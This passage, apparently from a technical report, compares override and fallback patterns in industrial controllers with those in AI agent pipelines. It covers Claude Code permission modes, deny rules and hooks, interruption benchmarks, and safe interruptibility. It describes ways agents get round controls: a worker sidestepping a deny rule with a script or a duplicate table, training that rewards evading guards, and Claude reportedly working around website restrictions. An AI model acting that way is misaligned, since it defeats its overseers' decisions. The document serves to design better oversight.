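Five percent of BCOOLER's choices were deliberate experiments, or about 14 of the 288 choices in a full day. It also retrained daily on the latest data, so its rule kept changing. Luo and colleagues tested new versions against dozens of known relationships, such as how a half-degree change in a chiller's setpoint affects energy use. In early versions, the networks had often based their predictions only on current conditions, regardless of the settings.

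A separate fixed rule still controlled how many chillers ran. Chillers weren't supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes.

The fixed rules controlled each plant by default, and BCOOLER's settings took effect only after an operator turned on a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce settings. The developers or Trane could also disable BCOOLER if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual stop, Trane had to turn the switch on again.

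The automatic return proved useful because some of the limits conflicted. At times no combination satisfied all of them, so BCOOLER had nothing to send. The old rules could then keep the building cool while engineers investigated the fault.

Another learned behaviour shows why the final check should measure the result. One chiller's sensor sometimes read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at the permitted 45°F in the pipe. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would make the water 2°F too warm. A limit on the pipe temperature could catch this even though the setpoint had not changed.

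BCOOLER and the fixed rules controlled the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and found that BCOOLER saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and about 13 percent at the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the larger saving was in the mixed-use building. The companies that developed the system ran the tests, but a comparison on alternate days is stronger evidence than Google's before-and-after figure. Engineers had also tuned the fixed rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat.

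Alternating also meant the fallback ran every other day, so any fault in it would probably have shown up quickly. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handoff because the previous controller's effects could linger. A fallback may therefore take over with warm water or too few chillers running, and it must be able to recover.

In both cooling systems, a learned controller proposes settings within limits, and a conventional controller applies or rejects them and can run the plant alone. The conventional controller's rules work from the current readings, so an operator can withdraw the AI's authority without knowing what its networks were computing.

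### A distillation column and a gas plant

The automation company Yokogawa has used reinforcement learning for a job that people used to do. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, its AI controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a plant owned by the chemical company JSR. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* reports that the test lasted 840 hours. According to the two companies, the AI could control operations that typically require staff to use judgement and move control valves by hand.

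Yokogawa (2022) says the algorithm can produce a reliable control policy in a limited number of learning trials, despite the many sensors and valves. The test was part of an industrial-safety project that the Japanese government subsidised, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. ENEOS Materials, which took over the JSR business, agreed to adopt the AI officially in March 2023, after the AI had controlled the column for almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023).

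In October 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced a larger deployment at the Fadhili gas plant. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents that directly control the removal of acid gases. A liquid containing amines absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the liquid.

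Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, evaluated them and introduced them in three phases. It also connected them to the plant's production control system so that they could use the existing safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. If those functions run separately from the agents, retraining an agent cannot change a trip limit.

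The reported results are 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, about 5 percent less electricity, and less manual intervention (Cook, 2025). These are company figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when they were announced.

An operator can't learn from the savings which mode each valve enters when an agent stops. The existing safety functions can shut equipment down, but something or someone must control the amine and steam to keep the gas flowing. People controlled the distillation column before the AI did, so the obvious fallback is for an operator to work the valves by hand. That handoff is harder than the one in a cooling plant, especially if the AI has been in control for a year.

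### What CISA and its partners recommend

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, known as CISA, published voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It recommends the following:

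- **Human oversight.** Plants should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Where AI does act directly, problems can grow before operators notice them, so safety thresholds or independent sensors should prompt a person to intervene.
- **Fallback.** Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Plants should set performance and safety thresholds for switching back, and include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency procedures.
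- **Language models.** AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these systems. One reason is that they can make up plausible but false information.
- **Skills.** Staff who rely on AI may lose the ability to run equipment by hand, so training should preserve it.

Google's operators had already found that reviewing and applying every recommendation was too much work. At one decision every five minutes, a person would have to approve 288 a day, and might soon do so with little thought. For a cooling plant with good limits and a working fallback, it seems better to let the AI make routine changes and call a person when a threshold is reached. Individual approval makes more sense when an action is rare, hard to reverse or outside the range the fallback can handle.

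The advice on language models is easier to defend. Engineers can test a simple trip thoroughly, but developers usually build randomness into a language model's output, as CISA notes. A model that gave the right answer in a test could therefore give a different one to the same readings during an emergency.

### Language-model agents in 2026

As of late 2026, there are few well-documented cases of language-model agents directly controlling plant equipment. According to the IEEE Computer Society, most industrial deployments of AI agents are still at an early stage, in which the agents monitor equipment and flag problems for people to review.

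In September 2026, ControlRooms launched a product with a similar role, a system of four AI agents that detects production problems and helps staff resolve them, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. When agents only advise, operators can override them by ignoring the advice. A convincing but wrong diagnosis could still lead an operator to move the wrong valve.

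Some companies are aiming for more autonomy. In June 2026, Honeywell introduced a product intended to provide "autonomous control room operations" for the petrochemical company Borouge International (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026). That phrase could mean anything from automated advice to direct control of valves. A buyer would need to know which actuators the software can move, who can stop it and what takes over when it stops.

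A plant could give a language-model agent the same authority as any other supervisory optimiser. The agent would write setpoints within fixed limits, and the local controllers would revert to their fallback mode if it stopped sending them. But a watchdog cannot detect a plausible but harmful setpoint that arrives on time, so the plant would depend mainly on the limits for protection. Fixed software should enforce those limits, because a second language model might make the same mistake as the first.

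### When no conventional controller can take over

A plant without a conventional fallback can stop, hold its last settings or hand control to a person. Stopping is the simplest option. The manual page *Communications Watchdog Timer* describes a controller that switches every output to manual and sets it to zero when the host computer stops communicating. This is sensible for an electric heater but not for a reactor's cooling pump.

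Holding the last setting works only while conditions stay roughly the same, as the refinery heater showed. A prepared setting for each actuator may be better. When an interlock acts, Rockwell Automation's PID block can either hold its last good output or move to a configured value. For a reactor, the prepared settings could be the valve positions that a safety trip would produce.

Handing control to a person keeps production going, but it requires an available operator who has stayed in practice. A plant could have its operators run the distillation column by hand for one shift a month, with the AI ready to resume. This would use some extra energy, but it would show whether the operators can still run the column themselves.

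It may also be possible to build the missing fallback. It wouldn't need to be as efficient as the AI, which might save steam by coordinating many valves in a way that simple loops cannot match. A few PID loops that hold the column at a lower production rate and use more steam could be enough. Engineers would have to test them from the conditions in which the AI normally leaves the column, because loops that work only from startup would fail when they had to take over from the AI.

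## Pausing, taking over and resuming an orchestrated AI pipeline

If the optimiser in a cooling plant stops, ordinary controllers keep the water cold. An orchestrated AI pipeline often has no such layer beneath it, because language models do the planning, the work and the checking. Even so, current agent products have close counterparts to several control patterns used in plants and cars.

Suppose a company wants a report on the electricity its sites used last year. A planner assigns tasks to three worker agents: one builds a table from the meter readings, one writes the text and one draws the charts. A checker compares every number with the meter readings and reports any mismatch to the planner.

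The table shows 480 megawatt-hours (MWh) for the North site, out of a total of 1,900. The company's energy manager knows that North's meter also counts a neighbour's car chargers, which used 70 MWh. The manager changes 480 to 410 in the table without telling the agents. The checker finds that 410 doesn't match the meter, the planner orders a new table, and within minutes the table shows 480 again. Every agent has done its job, but the pipeline has treated the correction as a disturbance and reversed it.

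The company could run this pipeline in Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as a program, built around a language model, that edits files, runs commands and can start further agents, called subagents. The main agent would be the planner, and the workers and the checker would be subagents. Each subagent normally starts with its own fresh context, which is the text available to the model while it works.

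### Permission modes and shared browsers

Claude Code's nearest equivalent to a hand-off-auto switch is its set of permission modes, which determine what the agents may do without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six. They differ in what happens when a worker tries to change a table in the project's folder:

| Mode | What happens to the worker's change |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the person first |
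| Accept edits | The change goes through |
| Plan | Claude Code normally blocks it until the person approves a plan |
| Auto | The change goes through, though a second model reviews riskier actions |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses it unless a rule or script allows it |
| Bypass permissions | The change goes through, as does almost everything else |

In late 2026, terminal sessions start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model called the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outsiders or deleting cloud storage in bulk. It also blocks some commands that would discard a person's unsaved work in Git, which tracks versions of files. But a worker can rewrite an ordinary table in the project's folder without the classifier's approval, so auto mode wouldn't protect the 410.

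The manager could switch to plan mode before correcting the table. The agents could then keep reading and researching but normally couldn't edit. Shift+Tab steps through the modes in a fixed order, so to get from auto to plan, the manager passes through the Manual and accept edits modes.

Switching back from plan mode to auto mode can be worse. If someone has enabled bypass mode, it comes between the two, so the manager has to pass through a mode with almost no checks. The pump discussed on the electricians' forum had the same problem, because its knob had to pass through Auto to reach Off. Enabling bypass mode also means that plan mode doesn't reliably block edits.

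If the person changes mode while the classifier is reviewing an action, Claude Code discards any verdict that wouldn't have been called for under the new mode, and usually asks the person instead.

If the table is on a web page, the manager and a worker may need to share a browser. *CowPilot* (2025) presents a browser extension with a fully autonomous mode and a "CoPilot" mode, in which a person and the agent work on the task together. *Magentic-UI* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a prototype with several ways to involve a person, including planning together, sharing the task and "action guards".

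A shared browser is like a shared steering column in that both parties act on the same thing. Suppose the manager takes over, corrects North's figure and sorts the table by size. If the worker resumes from its earlier view of the page, it may edit the row where North used to be and change another site's figure. The worker therefore has to look at the page again before its first click.

### Rules that outrank the agents

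In Claude Code, deny rules work much like interlocks because they apply in every permission mode. Ask rules make Claude Code ask the person before acting, and allow rules let an action run without asking. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If the company denies edits to the folder of meter readings, a rule allowing edits to one file in that folder has no effect.

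This order ranks types of rule, whereas Rockwell's motor block ranks command sources. In Claude Code, a deny rule normally outranks an allow rule no matter who set them, so an administrator can't use an allow rule to cancel a restriction a user has added.

The manager can add a deny rule for the corrected table while the agents are working, and the rule applies from their next action. The first worker then can't use its editing tools to restore 480. But the checker still reports a mismatch, and the planner may keep ordering a new table, much as a controller winds up when someone clamps its valve.

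The rule covers Claude Code's editing tools and the file commands Claude Code recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. For protection against any program, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and networks that commands can reach.

A scripted check, called a hook, can be more precise. Claude Code runs the company's script before a worker uses a tool, and the script can block the action. For example, it could compare the proposed table with a list of locked cells and reject any version in which North isn't 410. This check would be as simple to test as a temperature trip, and a worker could still add a missing site.

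If the script finishes without giving a decision, the action is neither approved nor blocked but goes through the usual permission process, as Anthropic explains. In auto mode, that process would let the worker change the table. An engineer writing the script faces the same choice as one wiring an interlock, where a broken wire can either stop the motor or go unnoticed.

Administrators can set rules that users can't loosen, and can disable auto or bypass mode for everyone. On a computer with no administrator settings and no business login, a user-installed mod (a type of add-on) can approve an action despite a deny rule. If the company manages the computer or the user has signed in with a business account, a deny rule outranks a mod by default.

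OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly separates the sandbox, which limits what it can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes administrators' requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which users can change during a session. Codex restores the defaults the next time it starts. The settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* combine defaults and requirements. They turn on automatic review of approval requests, and a requirement limits Codex to two sandbox modes, one read-only and one that can write in its workspace.

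### Telling the agents what has changed

Before the agents resume, the planner, the workers and the checker need to know that the table now says 410.

Claude Code saves every message, action and result, so a person can stop a session and resume it later. If the manager corrects the table overnight, the planner resumes in the morning with a record that is complete up to the stop but still shows 480. A controller has a similar problem when it returns to automatic with an outdated integral term.

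To reduce this problem, Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file the agent has read changes on disk. The note has the same purpose as a tieback signal.

The file-editing tool provides further protection because a worker has to specify the exact text it wants to replace. According to Anthropic, if the file has changed since the worker last read it, the edit goes through only if that text still matches exactly and unambiguously. Otherwise the worker has to read the file again. Suppose a worker last saw North at 480 and tries to change it to 475. The edit fails because the old text is gone, and the worker has to reread the table. If it changes South from 520 to 515, the edit goes through because that row hasn't changed. The 410 stays in place, and the result includes a warning that the file has other changes.

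This protection is weaker when a worker replaces the whole file. Older models had to read an existing file before overwriting it, but newer ones usually don't have to. A worker that builds a new table from the meter readings could therefore restore 480 without seeing 410.

A worker that reads the table again also can't learn who entered 410 or why. OpenAI has addressed this with standing instructions. A copy of the Codex instructions on Tech Dev Notes includes the rule "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make unless explicitly requested", on the grounds that the user made them. Another copy, in a code change titled *feat*, adds that Codex should stop at once and ask the user if it notices unexpected changes.

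These instructions suit one agent working with one person. In the example pipeline, a change that a worker didn't make may have come from another worker. Workers would keep each other's mistakes if they never reverted each other's changes, and they might stop constantly if they stopped at every unexpected change. The instructions would work better if the pipeline recorded who made each change. OpenAI advises against having two sessions modify the same files, which makes confusion about who made a change less likely.

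The planner may also be the last to learn about the 410, because it receives only a subagent's final result, not the steps in between. If a worker finds the 410 and keeps it but doesn't mention this in its result, the planner will have no explanation when the checker reports a mismatch.

The manager can avoid some of this by making the correction inside the session. In Claude Code's shell mode, a person runs a command directly, and the command and its output become part of the conversation, where the planner can see them. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* says these commands usually run outside the sandbox, so the person has more freedom than the agents.

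Undoing the agents' work could also remove the manager's correction. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before each edit, and Anthropic says its checkpoints can restore the files, the conversation or both to an earlier point. If a worker edited the table just before the manager corrected it, restoring the earlier copy could bring back 480. Checkpoints also can't recall an email or undo a change to a remote database.

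### Does the correction change the result or the goal?

Knowing that a person entered 410 still doesn't tell the planner what the person wants. This is the setpoint question from the heated tank, where an operator's choice of 78°C could be a step towards 80°C or a new target. The manager's correction could have at least three meanings:

| What the manager means | What the agents should change |
|---|---|
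| This table should say 410 | The table, and the total, text and charts that depend on it |
| The meter reading is wrong | Those items, and the reading that the checker uses |
| No site should include electricity used by neighbours | Those items, and the figures for every site with a shared meter |

The first changes only the result, but it still affects other parts of the report. The total falls from 1,900 to 1,830 MWh, and North's share from 25 to 22 percent. A worker then has to rewrite any sentence that gives North's share of the company's use as a quarter.

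With the other two meanings, the goal or the evidence has changed. If the checker keeps its old reading, it will report an error every time it runs. A checker that instead accepts any figure a person enters has the same weakness as setpoint tracking. If the manager accidentally types 41, the checker will compare 41 with 41 and find nothing wrong.

A better rule would route each mismatch according to who caused it. If a worker caused it, the planner should have the worker fix it. If a person caused it, the checker should leave the figure alone and tell that person about the 70 MWh difference. The manager can then confirm 410 or notice the typing error. This rule needs the record of who made each change.

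The manager can also change the goal directly. In plan mode, Claude Code lets a person open the proposed plan in a text editor and change it before work begins. Editing the plan is like changing the setpoint, while editing the table is like moving the valve. If the manager added an instruction to the plan to exclude neighbours' electricity, it would apply to every site, and the planner could see from it why North's figure differs from its meter.

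An instruction given in the conversation can be lost, because as the conversation grows, Claude Code replaces older parts with a summary that may omit detailed instructions. The classifier enforces a limit such as "don't change the table" by reading the conversation before each decision, so it may stop enforcing the limit if the summary omits it. Anthropic recommends putting lasting instructions in the project file CLAUDE.md and using a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

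### Comments, corrections and stops

A person working with agents mostly uses words, which are harder to measure than a driver's torque. "North looks high" may be only a comment, "North should be 410" is a correction, and "stop" should end the current work. Agent products partly avoid having to interpret the words by giving different keys and buttons different effects. In Claude Code they work as follows:

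| Person's action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Types a message and presses Enter | The agent finishes its current actions, then reads the message before its next step |
| Presses Ctrl+Enter to send a waiting message | Work that can continue in the background does so, and the agent reads the message; otherwise Claude Code interrupts the agent |
| Presses Esc | Claude Code cancels the current action, then sends any waiting messages or waits for an instruction |
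| Answers "No" to a permission request, with a comment | Claude Code refuses the action, and the agent continues with the comment in mind |
| Answers "No" without a comment | Claude Code refuses the action and stops the main agent's turn |

Amazon's Kiro coding agent has a similar division. *Queue steering*, from Kiro, describes how a person can steer the agent at its next safe point, queue messages until it finishes, or cancel the current work. Steering suits the 410, queueing suits a comment about the font, and cancelling suits a worker that is about to send customers the wrong report.

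As in a car, the threshold can be too high. A typed correction waits until the agent's current actions finish. By default, one command can run for two minutes before it moves to the background, and the agent can usually extend this to ten. The planner might not read the correction "North should be 410" until a worker's script has already made the charts with 480.

Sending the message at once lets the planner read it immediately, but workers may continue in the background with their old instructions. The first worker could still be building a table with 480 while the planner reads that the figure is wrong. The planner then has to pass on the correction or stop the worker.

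The threshold can also be too low, so a manager who answers "No" to refuse one action may stop the whole turn without meaning to. Conversely, if a background worker asks for permission, pressing Esc refuses only that action and the worker carries on. A manager who expected the key to stop everything may not notice that work is continuing.

In auto mode, people need to be more specific when they grant permission than when they restrict it. "Don't push" is enough for the classifier to block any upload of code to a shared repository. But "you can force-push" (upload code that overwrites the shared version) doesn't lift a block, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the person says it applies to later ones too. The difference makes sense because misreading an approval could destroy someone else's work, while misreading a restriction usually only causes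 a delay.

### Experiments on changing an agent's task partway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents respond to a new message during a task. It uses 165 web tasks on a forum, a coding site, a map, a shopping site and a shop's management pages. A language model rewrote each task as an incomplete or incorrect request followed by a message that fixed it, and the researchers reviewed the rewrites.

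Each agent first carried out the original request. The researchers then replayed the first 60 percent of its actions, inserted the new message, and let the agent continue. The message could add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. For comparison, the researchers also scored runs in which the agent never received the message.

When the message added a requirement, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

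| Model | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

The messages clearly helped, but even the best agent failed almost half the tasks. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The comparison also doesn't show how many failures the interruption caused, because an agent given the complete request at the start might have failed many of the same tasks.

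Of the three types of message, corrections of a mistake are closest to the manager's 410. Without a correction, most models completed almost none of these tasks. With one, Opus completed more than half within about 15 further actions. For all three types, success rose quickly over the first ten actions and then levelled off. A person who corrects an agent should therefore check its work soon afterwards, because an agent that hasn't adopted the correction by then probably won't.

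Interruptions rarely caused failures in tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. When the interruption added requirements, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model. The agents took about the same number of actions as before, though some wrote much more text. Haiku's output grew by an average of about 1,700 tokens (pieces of words) per task, compared with about 140 for Opus.

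When a user changes a task, an agent has to update its work as well as its instructions. One agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user said the trip should start at Randyland, a place in the same city. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. The equivalent failure in the electricity report would be a planner acknowledging the 410 but publishing a chart drawn from 480.

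Zou and colleagues also tested up to three messages in one task, each containing information the agent needed. Opus completed 5 percent of the tasks with no messages, 21 percent with one, 36 percent with two and 42 percent with three. DeepSeek's result fell from 21.2 to 20.6 percent with the third message, which Zou and colleagues interpret as later messages interfering with earlier ones. But the difference is one task out of 165 and could easily be chance.

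Late changes may be especially difficult for a model to handle. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models during long mathematics and programming problems. Performance fell by up to 60 percent when new information arrived late in the reasoning. Models did worse when they tried to use the new information, a failure the paper calls "self-doubt". Models under time pressure stopped reasoning and gave a wrong answer, which the paper calls "panic". These models could not act on a web page or a file, so the results apply to a pipeline less directly than those of Zou and colleagues.

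Two newer benchmarks test parts of the problem with voice agents. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) has 20 scenarios, each in four versions. In one version nothing changes, and in the other three the user changes the priorities, withdraws a task or adds one. The agent has to deliver five results normally, four after a withdrawal and six after an addition, so counting the results shows whether it dropped the withdrawn task. A user might withdraw a task because a family member has already found the answer, much as the energy manager had already found North's correct figure.

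*IHBench* (2026) tests whether an agent interrupted by a user can find its place again in an ordered procedure, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a subscription. A report pipeline needs the same ability, because after accepting the 410 it still has to redraw the chart and run the final check.

In all of these tests, the agent receives the change as a message or as new information in its prompt. A hand edit in a file is probably harder to handle, because the agents first have to discover it.

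### What can carry on without the planner

Claude Code has one clear form of shedding, in which auto mode pauses after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code then asks the person about each action, as in Manual mode, and auto mode resumes when the person approves one. This prevents an agent from being blocked repeatedly, but it depends on someone being there to answer. In an unattended run with no way to ask, Claude Code blocks the action and the agent keeps working.

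As well as a person to ask, the electricity report could have a simpler controller to fall back on, like the fixed rules that back up BCOOLER. This would be a short program that assembles the last accepted version of each part, calculates the total and the percentages from the table, and marks any part that the checker hadn't approved. It couldn't write a paragraph about why North used less electricity, but it could produce a usable draft by five o'clock if the planner failed at three.

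For this to work, the pipeline has to save each accepted part separately, along with the manager's corrections. Otherwise the fallback would start from an old table.

The company also needs a way to detect that the planner has failed. Claude Code stops background commands in unattended sessions after a time limit, which is 30 minutes by default for most sessions. This works like a watchdog timer for a stalled script, but it doesn't detect a planner that keeps ordering new tables on time. A count of repeated orders would catch that fault. If the planner orders the same table twice because of the same mismatch, the program should stop the loop and ask the manager.

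The manager may not answer an agent's question. By default, Claude Code leaves the question open, but a user can set it to close after one, five or ten minutes. The agent then continues on its own judgement and can ask again later. That is fine if the question is about which font to use. If the question is whether the 410 applies only to North or sets a rule for every site, it would be safer for the agent to keep the 410, finish the unaffected parts and hold the report until the manager returns.

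## Which patterns need a controller that is fixed and can be inspected

The manager can protect the corrected table with a deny rule without knowing anything about the planner. Making the planner resume from 410 is harder, because its own record of the job must match the table. Both are easy with an ordinary industrial controller. An engineer can read and set its internal state, it doesn't learn from being overridden, it acts on only one valve, and a few tests cover its logic. Learned controllers and agents may have only some of these properties, and each pattern from plants and vehicles depends on a different set of them.

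### A memory that an engineer can set

Back-calculation sets a PI controller's integral to match the operator's valve position. This works because the integral is the controller's entire memory, and only one value of it gives that position.

The planner in the electricity report keeps its memory in the conversation, any saved notes, its queued tasks and the separate contexts of its workers. To start it from 410, the manager would need a conversation that leads to 410. Many conversations do, and how the planner treated the other sites would depend on which one the manager used. It might exclude neighbours' electricity everywhere after one conversation, or report that North's meter is broken after another.

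A new value of the integral also replaces the old one, whereas a new message leaves earlier messages in the conversation. If the manager writes that North is 410, the earlier figure of 480 remains in the conversation, and perhaps also in a queued request for a chart.

The closest equivalent of back-calculation is to discard the planner's conversation and start a new planner from the saved files and a short handover note. This removes the old 480, but also anything useful the planner had worked out and not saved, such as why it ignored a faulty reading in March. A pipeline loses less in the restart if it keeps its state outside the model, in a table with each task's owner, status and accepted result. The manager can then set the entry for North exactly.

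Some learned controllers avoid the problem. BCOOLER chose its cooling settings from scratch every five minutes, so it carried little memory between decisions. Some fixed controllers have the problem in another form. The autopilot at Nagoya accumulated its correction in the angle of the stabiliser.

### Learning from being overridden

A PI controller's integral term may wind up while someone holds its valve, but its gains stay the same. A controller that learns from rewards may learn to avoid situations in which people override it.

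Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, ask when this happens. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change the behaviour it eventually learns. The answer can depend on a small detail of the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how many points each action will eventually earn, and both update the estimate after every step:

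Q-learning: new evidence = reward + value of the best action available next

Sarsa: new evidence = reward + value of the action taken next

Suppose a cart learns to carry parts across a factory. The short route passes through a doorway, where staff make the cart wait on half its trips so that a forklift can pass. The cart earns 10 points if it drives straight through, but only 2 if it waits, because the parts then arrive late. The long route always earns 8.

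Sarsa averages over what happened at the doorway, so it values the short route at (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points, and the cart learns to take the long route, where nobody stops it. Q-learning counts only the best action at the doorway, which is still to drive on, so it values the short route at 10. The cart then keeps using the short route, where staff can still stop it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The changed version uses the value of the action the agent would have chosen if it had not been interrupted. The proofs assume that the agent can still try all its options often enough, so constant interruption could disrupt learning.

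If staff want the cart to learn from being stopped, perhaps because the doorway is dangerous, they can lower the points for that route. This keeps a temporary stop separate from a change of goal, just as plant operators have a manual mode for one and a setpoint for the other.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents the result as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. The result covers only part of that problem, because it concerns what an agent learns from interruptions. An agent that can plan might read a description of its off switch and work out, without ever being interrupted, that the switch would prevent it from finishing its task.

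The choice of method still matters for language models. Developers often train agents by scoring whole attempts at a task, which is closer to Sarsa's average than to Q-learning's best case. If attempts stopped by a guard score zero and those that get past it score full marks, training rewards getting past the guard. Leaving stopped attempts out of the score would remove some of that pressure, but successful evasions would still need a penalty.

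*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that with several agents, each may also learn from interruptions of the others. The definition of safe interruptibility for a single learner doesn't extend naturally to a group, so the paper proposes a different one. In a pipeline that learned from its past jobs, the planner might stop giving tables to the worker whose tables the manager keeps correcting, and give them to one the manager never checks.

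An agent can learn from an override even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a worker saves a note that its editing tool couldn't change a table but a script could. The next worker to read the note may start with the script.

### Adaptive controllers in manual mode

Control engineers had a version of this problem with self-tuning controllers, which estimate how the process responds and adjust their gains to match. Suppose such a controller estimates that each extra percentage point of valve opening warms the tank by 0.5°C, and sets its gain to the inverse, 2 percentage points per degree.

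An operator now holds the valve at 60 percent in manual. The controller keeps calculating larger openings in the background, but the temperature doesn't respond because the valve isn't following them. If the controller learns from its own calculated output, its estimate of the valve's effect will fall, perhaps to 0.1°C per point, which would raise the gain to 10.

Bumpless transfer would hide the damage at the switch to automatic, because back-calculation would still set the output to exactly 60 percent. But the controller would now respond to every temperature change five times as strongly as before, and the loop might start to oscillate.

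One remedy is to have the controller learn from the valve's real position, as reported by the tieback signal. The operator's adjustments then become useful data about the process. But while the operator keeps the valve in one position, the controller gets no data about what the valve does. Many self-tuning controllers gradually discount old data so that they can follow changes, and without new data their estimates become less certain. If the controller discounts by 1 percent a second, its measure of uncertainty grows by a factor of 1/0.99 each second, or about 400 times in ten minutes. A little noise can then make the estimate very inaccurate.

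Engineers therefore usually freeze the adaptation in manual mode, and often also in automatic mode when the signals vary too little to be informative. They can do this because they know which few numbers adapt. The equivalent for an agent would be to keep its weights frozen and discard any notes it saved during the override, which is practical only if the notes are in a known place.

### What a blocked controller can do next

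If someone clamps the steam valve, the controller keeps signaling that valve to open further. It can't switch to another valve because it has only one output.

This property is separate from having a fixed rule. The autopilot at Nagoya had two outputs, and when the co-pilot overpowered it on the elevators, it kept moving the stabiliser. Still, an engineer could find both outputs on a diagram, and Airbus could disable the second by making the autopilot disconnect.

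An agent with a command line and a browser has far more ways to act than anyone can list. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some cases involved data that required a token or a fee, and others limits in Claude's own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier.

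They matter here because users often want an agent to work around obstacles, such as a missing file. But the agent has to distinguish an obstacle from a decision someone has made, and either may produce the same error message.

A worker in the electricity report could get around a deny rule without breaking any rule. If it can't edit the protected table, it can create a second table with 480 in it and have the report use that one. The manager's table would still show 410, but the published total would be wrong.

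One way to make a block hold is to put it at a point that every route has to pass. After the incidents, Anthropic restricted some types of internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). For the report, that point is publication, where a short script could check that the total uses 410, whichever table it came from.

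The other way is to end the attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the model can't try again. A latched interlock works the same way. This treatment suits a short list of serious cases. Many refusals result from something as trivial as a mistyped folder name, so ending the task after every refusal would cause the software equivalent of needless trips.

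### Logic that a few tests can cover

A temperature interlock like the one at Institute needs only a few tests. With a neural network, good results at the tested points give no assurance about the points between them, so engineers have to rely on statistics. To show with 95 percent confidence that a protection fails less than once in 1,000 demands, they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests would have to resemble real emergencies, and a new version of the network would need new tests.

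IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems on which the process industry's IEC 61511 builds, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, with each level requiring ten times as much risk reduction as the one below. The software tables in the 2010 edition list using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards, and a developer who does it anyway has to justify the choice in detail. The entry covers only fault correction and predates modern machine learning, but it is a fair sign of how assessors have approached AI in safety systems.

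Newer guidance is more open. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and as an aid in designing a safety function. Putting AI inside the safety function is the hardest to justify. The cooling plants use a conventional safety function as a guard instead.

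The technical report gives information and sets no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will have one part with requirements, one with guidance and one with examples. According to ISO/IEC, the series keeps the same three uses and is meant to guide people who develop safety-related systems. It has been slow to appear. Voting on a committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

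### A simple controller behind a complex one

A plant can use a controller that nobody can fully test if a simpler one can always take over in time. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the process. Engineers verify a simple backup controller and the small piece of decision logic that switches between the two controllers.

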